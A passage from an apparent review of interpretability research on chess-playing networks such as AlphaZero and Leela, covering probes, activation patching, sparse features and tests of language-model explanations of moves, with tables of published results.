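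The high accuracy in the early layers also needs checking. The network receives a candidate move along with the position, and two of the themes are pawn advances on one side of the board, so a probe could do well on these just by identifying the move. The study describes no control that would reveal this, such as a probe on the input or on an untrained network.

AlphaZero is also a counterexample. Schut and colleagues tested their concept vectors for the same suite's themes in the last block before the network's outputs and in the output branches. The vectors gave the correct ordering on 90% to 92% of unseen cases. The transformer may still lose these themes, since the two networks have different designs, but a network can play strongly without losing them.

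Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960. They describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20%, but in their table it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorised familiar patterns instead of learning general principles. The network's poor play in Chess960 fits that interpretation, but a probe can also fail on unfamiliar positions because it learned the wrong pattern from a small training set. Researchers would need many more Chess960 positions to tell these explanations apart, because the 40 for each theme are too few to train a reliable probe on Chess960 alone.

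### Can players learn a concept from the network?

All these probes start from concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues (journal version 2025) wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and players don't. They started from its search, assuming that when AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, some concept may explain the choice.

For a given position they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and several lines that it had considered but rated lower. They then looked for a concept vector v that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

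v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

The method looks for a simple vector that meets this condition, one with few large entries. The inequality can be reversed for a concept that AlphaZero plays to prevent.

Several vectors may fit at first. Suppose a layer has three activations. At the two steps of the preferred line they are (4, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 1), and at the same steps of a rejected line they are (2, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2). Either the high first number or the low third one could explain AlphaZero's choice. If a second rejected line begins with (3, 2, 0), the third number no longer explains the choice, because it is even lower there. Schut and colleagues included many rejected lines for this reason.

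They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two stages.

The researchers first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected other positions where the same vector separated good lines from worse ones. As the student network, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples they show, students improved more after training on a concept's own positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

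The second test was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games by top players. They kept a concept only if they could always rebuild its vector more accurately from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games than from those in the top players' games. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts.

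The test shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a concept that passes may still be known to human players. AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its activations might vary in more ways on positions from those games even if players knew every idea in them. Chess players would have to judge whether the direction corresponds to a new idea.

Schut and colleagues tested four of the world's best chess players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's move and main lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

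| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but Black's king is weaker with the pawn on h6, and White can later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight. Strong players already know how to provoke a pawn move, but Schut and colleagues think the quiet queen sacrifice it makes possible may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

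All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The last player solved only one more puzzle than before. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and each grandmaster saw a different set of concepts. A player could also have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style, without learning any specific concept. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores show.

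The study could not separate the effect of teaching grandmasters a concept from the effect of general practice, because it had no second group of players who worked through AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions. It did include that comparison for the student networks.

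## Can the computation behind a move be followed inside the network?

A probe can't show that a network uses a concept, so researchers also change some of the network's activations while it runs and check whether its preferred move changes. Such a change is an intervention, like the shifts along concept vectors that helped AlphaZero solve puzzles. An intervention works much like a removal value, but it changes activations instead of the board.

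Most of this work is on Leela, whose newer networks are transformers. These networks keep a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and update all the lists in each of 15 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which passes information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square by itself. The attention part has several heads, each with a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square receives from the others.

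At the end, the network gives every move a raw score, or logit. It calculates the logit from the lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The softmax function then turns the logits into the probabilities of the policy output.

### Copying one square from another board

In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6. White's queen keeps the king from escaping to g8, so Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network could find the knight move by looking ahead to the rook's move, or just by having learned that sacrifices near the king often work.

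Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested which of these Leela's network does when it runs without search. They used a method called activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example one with a piece missing. Then they reran the puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the network then gave the correct move a lower probability, the original numbers for that square must have contained information it used to choose that move.

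The result depends on how the board is altered. A large change would affect almost every activation, so the researchers looked for small changes that had a big effect on Leela's choice of move but little effect on a smaller, weaker version of the network. They also kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

At layer 10, the square where White's second move lands (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its numbers lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the square of the first move, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square of the first move (g6) in the late ones.

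One attention head seemed to carry information from h4 to g6. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single entry in its table to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, cut the correct move's log-odds by at least 1.5. A drop of that size reduces a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the table's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles the single entry's effect was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often rely on other routes as well.

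A probe could also predict White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that Leela's network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it compares several lines, as a search does, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other chosen puzzles.

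### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how the same network represents moves further ahead. Probes could still predict the fifth move of a line and, with low accuracy, the seventh, counting both players' moves.

Cruz also sorted the puzzles by whether successive moves landed on the same square. The head that linked h4 to g6 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. An explanation that fits one kind of sacrifice may therefore fail for another tactic, even if both lines are equally long.

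Another experiment used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about half the probability each. Cruz altered the square where the player's second move would land in one line, and this often made the first move of the other line more likely. The two probabilities add up to nearly 1, so lowering one raises the other. Because the altered square came from later in the line, its effect on the first move suggests that the network's preference depended partly on where each move would lead.

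Cruz acknowledges that these results can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The distinction may not matter much for explaining a single move. Even if the network chose the knight sacrifice because it recognised a pattern that includes the rook's move to h4, a faithful explanation would have to mention that move.

### Splitting a layer into sparse features

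Patching shows where the network stores important information, but not what the information is. In the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square has 768 numbers at every layer, and these can describe many things at once. Looking at single neurons seldom helps, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so the properties have to share neurons.

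A replacement layer is an attempt to separate them. Researchers train a much wider substitute for one part of the network to produce the same output from the same input, but allow only a few of its units to be active at once. Its output for a square is

ŷ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers, and each z is the strength of one sparse feature. Nearly all the z's are zero, so only a few terms contribute to the sum. A person can look up the positions where a feature is strongest and try to work out what those positions have in common.

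Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, built replacements for both parts of every layer in BT4, a stronger Leela network. Each of the 30 replacements has 16,384 features, for a total of nearly half a million. On each square, 30 features per replacement are active, so a single position produces 57,600 activations across the 64 squares.

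Three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, scored each feature from 1 to 5 on both how consistent its activations were and how complex the idea behind them seemed. They also scored ordinary neurons from the feed-forward layers.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Features from feed-forward parts | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Features from attention parts | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Ordinary neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

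The sparse features were much more consistent than the neurons, although the ideas that players recognised in them were still fairly simple.

The researchers then wrote rules to check some of their interpretations. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

| What the feature appears to mark | Precision | Recall |
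|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that an opponent's rook covers along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check that wins the player's rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A position with a value output above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

When the feature for a mating threat is active, the threat is there about two times in three. But the feature is inactive for nine out of ten such threats, so we can infer almost nothing when it is inactive. Lin, Jin and colleagues think recall is often low because their rules are broader than the features. The network might, for example, have separate features for different kinds of mating threat. If so, "mating threat" is too general a name for this feature, and someone still has to find a more specific one.

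Low precision is more serious because it means the interpretation is often wrong when the feature is active. Some of these errors may be weak activations that the rules count in full. The paper's table covers 21 interpretable features, so it can't show how many of the half million have a clear meaning.

### Building a pathway for each move

To find the features behind a particular move, Lin, Jin and colleagues subtract each active feature's contribution from the network and record the change in the move's probability:

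effect of feature f on move m = P(m without f) − P(m)

They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example. Next they find out how these features affect one another. They remove an earlier feature and measure the change in a later one, whose strength goes from a to a′:

(a′ − a) / a

If the change is more than 10%, they draw a link between the two. The resulting diagram leads from board features to a move, and each candidate move has its own diagram.

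The diagrams for a network's two top-ranked moves have little in common. The researchers took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. The average was 7%, or about 13 shared features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the figure was below 2%, or about three shared features. In a linear evaluator, everything that two positions share cancels when their scores are compared. Here the two moves share so little that a full explanation of the preference would need most of both lists.

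### A missed checkmate

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). A bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 gives the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7 (Qxd7).

The researchers changed the network in several ways and recorded the new probability of Qxh7+. They also tried removing a pawn from the board.

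| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's information from d3 to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features twice over | 0.7% |
| Copy a feature for the black rook's defence from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The three bishop features are in different layers and seem to do the same job, so the researchers think similar features elsewhere can make up for a missing one. This would explain why blocking the information had only a small effect. The 23.4% is a better guide than the 0.7% to what the bishop's information contributed through these features. The 0.7% came from subtracting features twice, which leaves the opposite signal, and the network might never produce that signal in a real game.

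The rook experiment is more convincing. Black has a rook on f7, but Black's own knight on g7 prevents it from defending h7. The feature is active on g7 and not on h7. If the researchers have interpreted it correctly, copying it to h7 should make the network respond as if the rook defended the pawn, which would make the queen's capture a mistake. As predicted, the capture's probability fell by two-thirds, and features related to a queen attack on h7 weakened or disappeared.

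The g2 pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate, yet BT4 clearly prefers the mate when either the pawn or the feature that detects it is removed. Lin, Jin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to White's defences. In their account, the pawn makes the queen on h3 and White's position as a whole appear secure, so the network favours cautious moves and is less sensitive to an immediate win.

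The effects of removing the pawn feature support this. A later feature connected with exchanging queens becomes 37% weaker. This feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected, with a correlation of 0.52. Another feature, which marks possible checks from an opponent's rook or queen, disappears from g2 and appears on g7.

These intermediate steps explain only a small part of the change. When the researchers subtracted the queen-exchange feature twice over, the probability of mate rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they removed the pawn feature. This subtraction also raised the probability of Qxd7 by 2 points, whereas removing the pawn feature lowered that probability from 26.1% to 0.3%. Copying the feature for possible checks from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by about 3 points, compared with 35 when they removed the pawn feature.

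The logits suggest another interpretation:

| Move | Logit before | Logit without the pawn feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 2.04 | 3.53 | +1.49 |
| fxg7+ | 2.26 | −0.79 | −3.05 |
| Qxd7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | −4.19 |

The mate's score rises by 4.54 relative to that of fxg7+, but two-thirds of this change comes from a fall in the score for fxg7+. So the network may mainly have lowered its scores for the alternatives rather than become much better at recognising the mate. The lower scores may be justified, because the queen on h3 loses the pawn's protection. A strong engine could test this by evaluating both alternatives with and without the pawn. If both are much worse without it, the network's response to the pawn is reasonable, and its mistake is scoring checkmate so close to them in the first place.

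The example is also unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. The researchers present several other cases, including the knight sacrifice on g6, where they found active features for a rook attack on h4 and later features that carried this information to g6. This agrees with the earlier patching results, although those came from a different network and method.

The replacement layers don't reproduce the original network exactly. The average size of their error is up to 30% of the average size of the output, and in some parts they explain as little as about 60% of the variation. The researchers make their changes in the original network, so the measured effects are real. But a pathway can't include anything the replacements fail to capture, however much it matters to the move.

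### The same network in different conditions

Once researchers have found what a feature or an attention head does in one position, it is tempting to assume that it always does the same thing. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a transformer design in which this isn't necessarily true. Like the Leela networks above, it keeps separate activations for each square. Before the softmax, the weight that one square gives to another is the sum of two parts:

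score = content + geometry

The content part depends on the activations of the two squares, and the network calculates the geometry part from a summary of the whole board. In an example with a white rook on c1, the content part highlights important pieces, and the geometry part highlights squares a rook's move away. Together they highlight a pinned black knight on c5.

Monroe and colleagues also report features for familiar ideas such as forks and pins, and for less familiar patterns. Because each activation belongs to a square, a person can see on the board where a feature is active or where a head gets its information. The design also made Leela stronger, by more than 100 Elo points. But an attention map doesn't show what information passes between squares or whether that information affects the move. The geometry part also changes with the position, particularly with the stage of the game,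 so a head may do one job in the opening and another in the endgame.

The researchers used the same design for Maia-3, which predicts the moves of human players. It takes the players' ratings as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested a version with eight layers of 16 heads at ratings from 700 to 2500. At each rating, Litman removed one head at a time and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The average depth of these effects is

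depth = Σ (layer × size of effect) / Σ (size of effect)

Suppose a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 6 each have an effect of 1. The average depth, weighted by effect, is 4. If the effect of the head in layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 5, although the head in layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Litman found a similar pattern. From the lowest rating to the highest, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect at all ratings. Two deeper heads, whose attention seems to follow the knight's moves, became four to eight times as important and accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500.

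The network's growing confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift, because the effects also moved deeper for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose. Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain it either, since checkmates in three moves showed no larger shift than checkmates in one.

An explanation of a knight fork based on the network's behaviour at 700 could therefore leave out the heads that matter most at 2500, even though the weights are the same. The study measures only attention heads, so it can't show whether the feed-forward parts change in the same way. Litman's ideas about what the deeper heads compute are tentative because they come mainly from looking at attention maps.

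### When the policy and the evaluator disagree

Most of these experiments explain why the policy output gives a move a high probability, but the evaluator is the value output. In Leela, the two outputs share the main body of the network, and Jenner and colleagues report that their findings also apply to the value output. Even so, the two outputs may prefer different moves.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calculated which move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. It found 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer had the right answer but the final policy chose another move. In these puzzles, the signs of look-ahead were still present, and the square of the player's second move still had an unusually large effect. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network chose a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles.

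The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. They shifted the activations so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. However, in a broader set of puzzles, the same shift also let the network solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The shift may encourage attacking moves in general, which would help with puzzles whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer.

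In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the value output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's choice. "The network prefers the safer move" may therefore be a faithful explanation of the policy's choice but would be false for the evaluator's preference. Leela can still find the correct move with enough search, which uses both outputs.

The value output is also harder to trace to particular squares than a move's logit is. The logit depends directly on two squares, so researchers know where the relevant information has to arrive, whereas the value output in Chessformer starts from an average over all 64 squares.

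Patching could still explain an evaluator's preference if researchers used the two positions being compared. They could run the network on the position after move A, replace one square's activations with those from the position after move B, and repeat this for each square. Replacing all 64 squares' activations at the same layer would turn A's score into B's, and the single-square replacements would show which squares account for most of the gap.

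## Can the reasons be put into words that hold up?

A player shown a pathway of features or a map of important pieces still has to work out the reason for a move. A language model can write that reason as a fluent sentence, but a sentence that fits the two boards being compared may not hold for other boards.

In an example from Press and Golubev, Stockfish's best move is a pawn capture on d4, and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. On sample boards from several moves later, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true after the pawn capture and false after the queen capture. The sentence is short, accurate and easy to check. But it is still true if the player captures on d4, then makes a mistake a few moves later and loses the advantage, so the pawn on d6 can't by itself explain why the position was good.

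### Testing a reason on new boards

Press and Golubev built a test around this kind of failure. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and the alternative lost it. Stockfish 18 played on after each move for at least six plies, until the position was quiet, with no check and no obvious capture. It then branched into several plausible lines, which gave three groups of boards for each starting position:

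- 12 positive boards, which follow the best move and keep its advantage
- 12 negative boards, which follow the weaker move
- 8 nearby negatives, which follow the best move until the player with the advantage makes a later mistake

Each nearby negative shares its whole history with a winning line except for the last two plies, so the boards look very similar.

The language model sees four positive and four negative boards. It then proposes up to three motifs, each a yes-or-no property of a position, which it writes as short Python functions. The researchers run these functions on the remaining eight positive boards, the remaining eight negative boards and all eight nearby negatives, which the model has never seen. A motif's generalization score is the lowest of three accuracies:

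score = min(share of positives where it is true, share of negatives where it is false, share of nearby negatives where it is false)

Suppose a motif is true on seven of the eight positives, false on six of the eight negatives and false on two of the eight nearby negatives. Its score is 2/8, or 25%, however well it did on the first two groups.

Language models did badly when simply asked for general chess ideas. In one position, Anthropic's Opus 5 proposed a motif that required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. The motif from another Anthropic model, Fable 5, required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. Both motifs fitted the eight boards the models saw, but they were also true on every nearby negative, so they scored zero. A minority of the answers were much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed a motif in which an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's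 king, and it scored 87.5%.

### Collecting motifs before explaining a move

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first builds a collection of motifs that are useful in general. It uses 200,000 positions from games between strong players on Lichess. Half are clearly better for the player to move, at +125 to +250 centipawns, and half are clearly worse by the same margin. At each of 100 steps, a language model proposes one motif, and a program measures how much more often it holds in the winning positions:

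Δ = P(true in a winning position) − P(true in a losing position)

The motif "The player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. The program rejects any motif with a Δ of one point or less.

The program also rejects motifs that mostly repeat an earlier one. If an existing motif is true in more than 70% of the winning positions where the new one is true, the new motif replaces it if its Δ is higher and is rejected otherwise. One candidate described a surplus of pieces other than pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was ahead in material in all of them. Its Δ was only about 10 points, so the program discarded it. After each rejection, the program gives the language model the reason, often with positions where the motif failed, before the model tries again.

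To explain a particular move, the program checks how well each stored motif fits the eight sample boards. A motif's fit is the percentage of positive boards on which it is true or the percentage of negative boards on which it is false, whichever is lower. The program ranks motifs by Δ × fit and keeps the top three.

The program words the explanation last. It records which part of a motif's code made the motif true and which facts about the board that part used, then puts them into a sentence. A language model makes the sentence easier to read, and a script checks details such as where the pieces stand. For a 2022 game between Magnus Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, the recorded facts included a white bishop on d3 that attacks g6 and h7, a white queen on a3 that attacks f8, and no similar attacks near White's king.

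The generalization score applies only to the code, though. The sentence may leave out a condition that the code requires, which would make it a broader claim than the one the researchers tested.

### Results in chess and Go

BinProp raised the average score for all eight language models that Press and Golubev tried. The researchers repeated the experiment in Go, using KataGo's scores instead of Stockfish's.

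| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
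| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |

The average gain in chess was 15.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 17.9. Only DeepSeek's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison is uneven because BinProp can draw on 200,000 scored positions, while the direct method has only eight boards. But BinProp is meant to use that extra data, since a motif that has already separated thousands of winning positions from losing ones is less likely to depend on where one pawn stands.

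The scores are hard to interpret. Each is the lowest accuracy over three groups of eight boards, so a rule that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35%. Every average in the table is lower, but this doesn't show that the motifs are less informative about chess than a coin toss. Boards in the same group share much of their history, so a motif tends to give the same answer on all of them, and it scores zero if that answer is wrong for any one group. An average of 29.6% could therefore come from some motifs that hold up very well and many that score zero. But a rule whose answers vary at random can outscore one that is always wrong about one group. BinProp's more complicated motifs may benefit from this, and comparing them with rules that give random answers would show how much.

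Some of the 192 motifs BinProp found across the eight models are very complicated, and 19 of Fable 5's 20 combine several ideas. One is called "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge". It holds if the queens are off and the player is ahead in material, or if material is equal and the player has at least two advantages from a list that includes passed pawns, active rooks and the bishop pair. Both cases also have safety conditions. Saying that this motif is present therefore explains very little unless the program also reports which condition was met. Opus 5 scored almost as well as Fable 5 with 30 motifs, 20 of which each involve only one idea.

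Further experiments show that checking motifs against the sample boards clearly matters, but the benefit of the feedback and the ranking formula is uncertain. In short runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed motifs without seeing earlier attempts or feedback. With four of the models, choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the sample boards worked about as well as using BinProp's ranking. Ignoring the sample boards was much worse and reduced GLM-5.2's score from about 23% to 1%.

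In Go, direct questions again produced motifs tied to fixed places, such as three black stones on a particular segment of the board. BinProp's motifs used ideas that Go players would recognise. One estimates territory from the stones nearby. Another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties (the empty neighbouring points a group needs to stay on the board).

The researchers also applied BinProp to move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They list three motifs that hold in a continuation after that move but not in continuations after KataGo's top three alternatives. Because there were dozens of motifs to choose from, finding three like this is weak evidence about why the move was good.

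The same method improved every model's score in shogi and seven of the eight scores in draughts. The exception, Fable 5, fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

### Masters' choices and a ten-feature evaluator

Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, and the players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, so titled players may have no preference.

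Two masters who judged the same question chose the same explanation only 63% of the time. On questions where the masters were unanimous, they preferred BinProp's explanation in 74.6% of choices. There were only 71 such choices, so the interval is even wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%. Thirteen of the 15 masters more often chose the explanation with the higher generalization score, which suggests that the score measures something players value.

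Press and Golubev also checked whether motifs with higher generalization scores help to choose moves. They drew many sets of ten motifs and turned each set into a small linear evaluator, counting a motif as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. They fitted the weights to Stockfish's scores on the 200,000 positions, then tested each evaluator on pairs of new positions, one reached through Stockfish's best move and one through a weaker move. An evaluator agreed with Stockfish if it scored the first position higher. Across the sets, the correlation between the motifs' average generalization score and agreement with Stockfish was 0.66.

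Some correlation was to be expected, because both measures reward a motif that is true after the best move and false after the alternative. The evaluators are stricter, because they also need each motif's weight, which comes from other positions, to be about right relative to the other nine. The correlation doesn't show how often any of these evaluators was right. Ten yes-or-no features allow at most 1,024 different scores, so many pairs of positions probably tie.

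The contributions of the ten motifs would faithfully explain a small evaluator's preference, but not Stockfish's. BinProp does not claim to report the engine's own reasoning. It never examines the network, so its explanations would be the same for any engine that produced the same lines and scores, however that engine calculated them.

### True claims and relevant ones

A program can calculate whether a motif written as code holds in a given position. QBKG and the chess rationales of Das and Chernova had a similar safeguard, because their reasons came from terms a program had computed. A language model writing freely about a position may describe the board itself incorrectly.

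A language model's own evaluation of a position can be very unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* asked six models from 2025 to score positions without pawns, then to score the same positions with the board rotated 180 degrees, which leaves their value essentially unchanged. The most consistent model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal.

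Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to guide a language model's explanations of chess moves with concepts from the chess network Leela. They trained probes on Leela for 21 of the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and passed pawns. To explain a move, their program compares each probe's output before and after the move, then gives GPT-4o the concepts that changed most, an engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on enemy pieces.

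The probes were right 91% of the time on average, but the researchers trained and tested them only on the 5% of positions with the highest value for a concept and the 5% with the lowest. This is weak evidence that the probes can measure the small changes a single move usually causes. As with Sadikov and colleagues' tutor, describing what a move changes doesn't explain why that move is better than another.

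Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves without knowing which method had produced each one. The ratings below run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a chess site | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 15.6 |
| An earlier neural network (2018) | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 27.1 |
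| GPT-4o with an engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 28.5 |

GPT-4o alone was much more fluent than the site's users but much less accurate. The earlier network had the highest rating for correctness, partly because its comments contained so little that could be wrong. One was "Black moves his queen to a safe square."

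Adding the evaluation and concepts reduced the share of comments with illegal moves or nonexistent pieces from 46% to 20%. It also reduced mistakes about immediate tactics from 46% to 26%, but mistakes about long-term advantages stayed at 28%. The list of attacks, which was included to stop the model from mentioning nonexistent pieces, may account for some of the improvement.

Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, a language model that is given an engine's analysis and rates relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Its ratings correlated with the players' at 0.40 to 0.56, better than measures of shared wording did. But it did not rate correctness separately, and it rated GPT-4o's relevance at 0.79, while the players rated it at 0.49.

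In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to divide a comment into separate claims and check whether each is correct, using a set of more than 15 chess tools. For example, a comment might praise a queen move to e4 because it centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to advance along the e-file. The tools confirm that the queen is in the centre, but show that it doesn't attack b4 and that a pawn on e5 blocks the file, so only one of the three claims is true.

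Researchers tested recent language models on 325 moves. Some could use chess tools, including Stockfish, while writing. For 125 of the moves, the researchers also had a list of the ideas in an expert's commentary and measured how many each model mentioned.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
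| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.4 made far fewer false claims with tools but mentioned no more of the experts' ideas. Without tools, it was also poor at identifying bad moves. It criticised 39 of 265 moves, close to the actual number of mistakes, 41, but most of the 39 were sound. With tools, it criticised 43 moves, including all 41 mistakes. This mainly shows that it could use Stockfish's scores, because Stockfish had also determined which moves counted as mistakes.

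The false claims that remain are mostly about tactics. A tool can confirm which squares a piece attacks, but the language model still has to judge whether an idea works against the best defence.

The check on individual claims is also imperfect. Four players reviewed 50 claims. They agreed with 83% to 94% of the judge's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances, partly because the researchers counted an answer of "mostly correct" as incorrect. The real error rates may therefore be higher than those in the table.

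Even so, the method catches errors that other judges miss. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 comments in which at least half the claims were false. Kim and colleagues' judge rated 39.8% of these comments highly for relevance.

Truth and generalization are separate requirements. "Black has a pawn on d6" would pass any check on individual claims, because the pawn is there. Hebbar and colleagues' comparison with experts' ideas partly separates relevant truths from trivial ones, but it gives no credit for a sound idea that the chosen expert didn't mention, and it doesn't penalise a comment for surrounding good ideas with trivial ones.

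Press and Golubev ran Kim and colleagues' method on their own test, with Fable 5 as the writer. It averaged 5.1%, slightly above the 3.1% from asking directly. For one of Karpov's moves in a 1980 game, the concept-guided comment mentioned a centralised knight, while BinProp combined equal material, king safety and attacking pressure. The low average partly reflects how the comments were scored. Fable 5 had to translate each comment into code, and a comment scored zero if no working translation passed two checks. A comment written to describe one move may also be useful without containing a rule that covers later positions.

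### Plans that a player can follow

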